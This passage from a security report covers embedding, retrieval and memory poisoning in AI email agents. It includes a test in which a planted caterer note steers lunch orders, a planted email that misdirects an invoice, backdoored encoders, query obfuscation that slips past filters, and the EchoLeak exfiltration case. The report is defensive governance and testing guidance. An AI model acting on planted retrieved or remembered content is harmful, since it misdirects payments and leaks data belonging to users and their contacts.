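| Time of the request | Claim still in memory | Claim retrieved | Ordered from Green Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next session | 120 | 102 | 51 |
| After 10 sessions | 118 | 83 | 42 |
| After 40 sessions | 115 | 46 | 24 |

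Here the overall effect falls from 25.5% to 12% because the agent retrieves the claim less often, as newer notes compete for the same places. The memory system has kept almost everything, and the agent still follows the claim about half the time when it retrieves it. A request that mentions caterers might bring the claim back. An expiry date would reduce the figures in the first column, while requiring the agent to confirm a supplier before ordering would reduce those in the last.

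Testers should finish by deleting the newsletter and the original note, then asking the agent to order lunch again. If it still orders from Green Fork, a copy remains somewhere, and the owner's procedure for removing a false memory is incomplete.

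## Deciding who oversees the embedding layer

In a typical system, one company trains the encoder, another hosts the vectors and a third runs the agent. If the database keeps returning a false note after someone deletes it, the company running the agent has to find out why, even though it may not have trained the encoder or run the database. Outside bodies, such as standards groups, independent evaluators and regulators, can also set requirements or check the results. The table compares what each party can observe and change, and what it loses when the embedding layer fails.

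| Party | What it can observe | What it can fix | What a failure costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's developer | Its training data and test results; for a hosted encoder, also the texts customers send | The encoder's training, and how much notice customers get of a new version | Reputation, and usually little money |
| Database vendor | Stored vectors, searches, scores and logins across many customers | Access controls, separation of customers, logs and default settings | Lost customers, and compensation up to the limit in the contract |
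| Organisation running the agent | The search, the results, the agent's action and any complaints | The collection, permissions, choice of suppliers and the agent's powers | Misdirected payments, leaked data and legal penalties |
| Outside bodies | Whatever others report or let them test | Nothing directly, but they can publish results, set rules or impose penalties | Almost nothing |

### The case for and against each party

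A developer can fix a fault in an encoder once for all its users. If 2,000 companies each spend three days searching the same encoder for a backdoor, they use 6,000 days of work, and most won't have the skill or training data to find one. But many failures depend on things the developer never sees, such as the customer's documents. Chang and colleagues found that a planted text's chance of being retrieved depends on the genuine documents it competes with. Customers also have to re-embed their collections when the developer retrains the encoder. The developer of a free encoder may be a university team that stopped working on it years ago and has no obligation to its users.

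Developers also have little financial reason to do more. Software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at about a year's fees, and encoding is cheap. A customer that paid $1,000 a year for encoding and lost $50,000 to a misdirected payment might recover only $1,000, even if it could prove the encoder caused the loss.

The database vendor can protect thousands of customers by changing a default, for example by rejecting any search that doesn't name a tenant. It may also notice that one stolen account is writing odd vectors to several databases. However, the vendor can't tell whether a stored text is true or what an agent did with it. Making the vendor more responsible for content would mean giving it more access to that content, which conflicts with the encryption and separation that protect it.

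Only the organisation running the agent can connect a search with what the agent did next. It also chose the suppliers, and it can remove a document or a permission the same day. But it can't look inside an encoder it bought, and a small firm may employ nobody who understands vectors. The organisation also doesn't suffer all the harm from an attack. If an agent sends a phishing link to all of a user's contacts, as GPT-4o did in Chang and colleagues' tests, the contacts are the main victims.

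Outside evaluators can run the same test on competing encoders and have less reason than developers do to hide a bad result. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* argues that if the company that supplies a model also checks its output with the same kind of model, the two will share blind spots. Mend sells independent checks, but the argument is sound and applies equally to a developer that writes the safety test for its own encoder.

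Outsiders may also be needed because no customer or developer has enough reason to pay for a check alone. Suppose a yearly check costs $20,000 and would prevent $100,000 of losses, spread evenly over 50 customers. Each customer would save only $2,000, and the developer might avoid losing $5,000 of business. So customers would have to share the cost or demand the check in their contracts, or a regulator would have to require it. But an outsider's certificate for one version of an encoder is weak evidence about the next version, or about how either will behave on a particular company's mail.

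The organisation running the agent should be responsible for the whole embedding layer, because it decides what depends on similarity scores. It can require the developer to disclose test results and announce changes, and the vendor to keep customers' data separate. Outside checks are most valuable where the people who could be harmed had no part in those decisions.

### What OWASP covers

The best-known guidance on these risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents, says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline.

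OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* covers unauthorised access, leaks between users of a shared database, inversion and poisoned data. It also covers unwanted changes in a model's behaviour, such as less sympathetic answers about student debt after retrieval. OWASP recommends permission controls, checks on data sources, review and labelling of combined data, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. These measures all concern the data around the encoder. The entry has no recommendation to test the encoder, record its version or approve changes to it.

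The entry fell to ninth in the 2026 edition, which OWASP published in August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes its scope as unchanged, but Respan's summary goes beyond the 2025 text's focus on RAG to include agent memory, semantic caches and deduplication software. An article that SC Media produced with OWASP also mentions memory and semantic search, and warns that one customer may be able to infer information about another's documents even when the login system works.

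Faults in the encoder fall mainly under entries other than the embeddings one. Supply Chain, now fourth, covers a downloaded model that is not what its publisher claims. Data and Model Poisoning, fifth, covers backdoors and poisoning during the creation of embeddings. If a company assigns someone only the embeddings entry, the encoder may have no owner. Contracts should state the list's year, because LLM08 meant embeddings in 2025 and means Hidden Context Exposure in 2026.

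OWASP first published a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025. Its sixth entry, Memory & Context Poisoning, is a closer fit for long-term memory. Its advice includes separating users' memories, expiring unverified ones and not letting an agent automatically save its own output as trusted memory. The last measure would have stopped the lunch order from creating a second note that seemed to confirm the first. An email agent that searches documents and keeps memories needs both lists.

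### How many recorded incidents involve embeddings

For the 2026 list, OWASP for the first time compared its community's judgement with a record of real failures. It collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The community vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

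The number that fell under embeddings does not appear in the announcement from OWASP (2026) or in the accounts by Invicti, Respan and ReversingLabs. Nor can anyone work it out from the entry's rank. Suppose the ranking depends on

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

with both parts on a scale from 0 to 1. An entry with a vote of 0.30 and no incidents scores 0.225. An entry with a vote of 0.20 and an incident score of 0.30 also scores 0.225. OWASP may scale its figures differently, but any mixture of this kind hides the count. Prompt injection came first in the list, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

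Even a published count of embedding incidents would depend on how its compilers defined the categories. OWASP's 2025 entry on embeddings gives the example of a job applicant who hides instructions in a résumé, which a RAG system later retrieves. According to Respan, the 2026 entry separates embedding weaknesses from prompt injection because attacks on embeddings exploit similarity search and often need no instructions. The résumé could therefore count as an embedding incident under the 2025 edition and as prompt injection under the 2026 edition.

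Real cases have the same ambiguity. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, let an outsider expose private data by sending an email that Copilot later retrieved. Someone classifying the flaw could reasonably file it under prompt injection, information disclosure or embeddings.

Totals also depend on what counts as an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a public dataset, separate from OWASP's ranking exercise, in which an incident can have several OWASP labels. It includes attacks that researchers have only demonstrated and an entry for each test in a well-known vulnerability scanner, so a count from it would mix actual harm with possible harm.

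If OWASP did publish a low figure for embeddings, it would mean that few documented incidents were labelled as embedding problems. That would be a reason to spend first on limiting agents' permissions, where both the vote and the incident record indicate high risk. The failure rate would still be unknown, because nobody knows how many searches or systems the incidents came from.

Public records could also miss most failures. The expected number of published incidents is

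failures × P(noticed) × P(traced to the embedding layer) × P(published)

If 1,000 failures occur and people notice 10% of them, trace 20% of those to the embedding layer and publish 10% of the traced cases, the public record will contain two. These rates are invented, but people probably notice only a small share of failures, because a database that returns a planted passage reports no error.

OWASP gives a different reason for the low count of prompt injections. It argues that security teams work hard to stop them, so fewer successful ones become public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried. Figures for blocked attempts would help to distinguish between the two explanations. There is even less reason to assume that strong defences explain a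 low count of attacks on embeddings, since many owners don't log the scores or passages they would need to recognise an attack.

### NIST and MITRE ATLAS

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to assigning duties. In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, NIST asks organisations to document who is responsible for managing AI risks, monitor risks from third parties, and include pre-trained models in regular monitoring and maintenance. A bought encoder is a pre-trained model, so under this framework the company that uses it should keep checking it. In its 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST also tells organisations to reassess a model's risks after adding RAG. Neither document sets a test or a pass mark for encoders.

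NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes poisoning of a RAG system's collection and cites Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack. The taxonomy helps a company decide what to test but does not determine who should run the test.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques from MITRE, a US non-profit. Its RAG Poisoning entry covers harmful content in an indexed source, and its Retrieval Content Crafting entry covers writing text so that users' queries will retrieve it. The AI Agent Context Poisoning entry includes attacks on an agent's memory. A backdoored encoder fits the general entries on manipulated models and compromised supply chains. ATLAS assigns no duties either, but its shared names help a customer and a database vendor confirm that they are investigating the same kind of attack.

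Companies that already follow one of these frameworks don't need a separate programme for embeddings. The 2026 OWASP list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including NIST's and ATLAS. OWASP's *Resources Library* also has a crosswalk that connects 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to existing controls. An auditor can use these mappings to add the encoder and its database to one of the company's existing reviews.

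### Whether EU rules reach an encoder

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. It defines these as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a more practical test, under which a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. An encoder outputs only a vector, so it fails the second condition regardless of size.

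This test is only indicative, so under the guidelines a model that fails it can exceptionally still count as general-purpose if it is general and capable enough. A regulator might argue that an encoder qualifies because it can support search, classification and grouping on almost any subject. Its developer could answer that the encoder only places similar inputs close together, and that other software performs the tasks. The developer's argument seems stronger, so most encoders probably fall outside these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

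Many encoders start from a language model that is itself general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A common estimate is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this estimate, training a language model with 8 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so the one-third threshold is 5.8 × 10²³. Converting the model into an encoder with 100 billion tokens of contrastive training would take about 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. A company that converts someone else's language model would therefore rarely take on the duties this way.

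The Act can still affect an encoder through the system that contains it. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use, so OWASP's résumé example would normally come under stricter rules. An ordinary email assistant isn't normally high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. This exempts the suppliers of many popular encoders, whose users often have no contract to rely on. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, so companies should check when each duty applies.

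Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) describes this new duty as not aimed at the agent risks in OWASP's list. A company that sells database software might have to report a flaw that lets attackers write vectors without permission. A planted email would be much harder to classify as a vulnerability when the search ranked it as designed.

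### Where a running check belongs

Tests before launch can't cover every message, so the system also needs checks while it runs. The system can check the query before the search, the retrieved items before they reach the language model, or the action before it takes effect.

A query check is quick and can stop an openly harmful request early. It is poorly suited to finding planted text, because the person asking is usually innocent. Nothing in the request "Order lunch for Thursday" shows that memory contains a false note about a caterer. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026), in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, found that text filters and retrievers can disagree about the same query. A query that passes the filter still needs later checks.

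A check on retrieved items has more information, because it can use each item's author, age and access rights as well as its text. Respan places the useful controls for embedding weaknesses at this point. Nawal and colleagues' tests showed that the check should read the request together with the items. Even then, it may pass a false statement that looks like an ordinary business message.

A check on the agent's actions can enforce the limits recommended earlier for payments and new recipients. OWASP gives similar advice on excessive agency, which Respan summarises as sending privileged calls through fixed rules that recheck the intent and details when the agent acts. OWASP has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to enforce such controls while an agent runs. But an action check doesn't protect a person who reads a false answer and acts on it.

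The number of false alarms also matters. Suppose an email agent makes 10,000 searches a day, retrieves five items each time and attempts 300 risky actions. If each kind of check wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, the company gets about 100 false alarms a day on queries, 500 on retrieved items and three on actions. A person can review the three on actions, but the checks on queries and retrieved items should mostly act automatically, for example by removing an item that the user has no right to read, and send only the clearest cases to staff.

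Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to adding ever more gates. He told ReversingLabs that agents behave differently on every run, so nobody can approve their behaviour in advance, and that companies should instead detect failures quickly and adapt. This is a good argument against relying on one test before launch, but it is less convincing for a bank transfer, which may be impossible to recover by the time anyone notices the mistake. For the email agent, the first priority should be a firm check on risky actions, followed by permission and source checks on retrieved items, with a query filter as a useful extra.

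The checks should also fail for different reasons. If a query filter uses the same vectors as the retriever, one backdoor could defeat both. A rule that compares a payment address with the company's supplier records doesn't depend on the encoder.

### Dividing the duties for an email agent

A company of 300 people that runs the hypothetical email agent on a bought encoder and a hosted database should name one manager as the agent's owner, responsible for the whole system. The security team should report to someone else, so that the owner, who wants the agent to launch, can't overrule a failed test.

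| Duty | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Test retrieval, memory and actions before launch, every quarter and after major changes | Security team | A senior manager outside the agent's team |
| Log queries, scores, retrieved items and actions | Engineers who run the agent | Security team, which controls access to the logs |
| Approve a change of encoder | Agent's owner | Security team, which can block the change |
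| Announce new versions and keep the old one available during a switch | Encoder's provider, under contract | Engineers, by encoding fixed sentences every day |
| Keep customers' data apart and report suspicious access | Database vendor, under contract | Security team, with two test accounts |
| Decide whether a leak is a reportable data breach | Legal team | Data protection officer |

The company needs contracts to cover the duties that only its suppliers can carry out. It should ask the encoder's provider for at least 90 days' notice before it withdraws a version, and for the test results missing from the model card. The database vendor should agree to keep records of logins and writes and hand them over during an investigation. If a supplier refuses, the owner can still buy the service, but should record the gap and give the agent fewer powers.

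For each search, the log should record the time, the user, the encoder and index versions, and any permission filter, along with the queries, passages and actions needed to trace a bad answer. It should also list the ten highest-ranked items with their scores and sources, even if the model reads only five. The extra five show which genuine items a planted one displaced and how close their scores were. At 100 bytes per item, 10,000 searches a day produce about 10 megabytes of item records, so storage is no reason to leave them out. Elastic (2025), which sells search and logging software, also recommends recording prompts, outputs and details of tool calls. The engineers need these to connect a retrieved item with an action.

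OWASP recommends logs that nobody can change, but these can conflict with privacy law, which may give people a right to have their data erased. The company can put item identifiers, scores and versions in the unalterable log and keep queries and passages in a separate store that allows deletion. Identifiers can still be personal data, so records in both places need an expiry date. Six months is a reasonable starting point for this agent, because a planted memory may not cause harm for weeks.

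Engineers begin an encoder change with a written request. Sonatype's *LLM Embedding Security* stresses the need to know which version of a model, library or data source produced an embedding, and the request should list these for both the old and new systems. The engineers then build the new index beside the old one. The security team repeats its tests on both indexes, including tests of filters and cache thresholds that depend on the vectors.

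Both encoders should face the same questions, because comparing two overall percentages wastes information. Suppose the old encoder returned planted emails for 120 of 200 questions and the new one for 130. On 25 questions only the new encoder returned the planted email, and on 15 only the old one did. A simple test divides the difference by the square root of the total:

z = (25 − 15) / √(25 + 15) = 1.58

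A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in nine if the encoders were equally vulnerable, so the team should run more questions before deciding that the new encoder is worse. The owner shouldn't approve the change until the security team has the results, unless the old version has become dangerous to keep. In that case, the agent can run without sending or payment tools while testing continues.

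The company should bring in an outside reviewer when:

- it plans to let the agent make payments, run code or write to new recipients without a person's approval;
- it wants to use an encoder whose origin it can't document for a task that could seriously harm people;
- a planted item has led to a harmful action, or one customer's data has reached another;
- the fixed sentences suddenly produce different vectors and the provider can't explain why.

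The reviewer should have no part in selling the encoder, the database or the agent, and should report to the senior manager who checks the security team's tests. Respan advises testers to label anything they couldn't test as untested. This matters because a reviewer without the encoder's training data can't rule out a backdoor.

Suppose a supplier complains that an invoice went to the wrong address. The engineers find that the agent retrieved a note containing that address, with a score of 0.81, and that the note came from an outsider's email three weeks earlier. The fixed sentences still produce the same vectors, so an encoder update is an unlikely cause. A stolen database password is also unlikely because, according to the database vendor's records, the company's own ingestion service wrote the note. The security team removes the note and its copies, then searches the log for other tasks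 that retrieved them. The owner blocks sending to new addresses while the legal team decides whether to report a breach. Because a planted item led to a harmful action, the senior manager calls in the outside reviewer, who first asks why the agent could save a payment address from outside mail and use it without approval.
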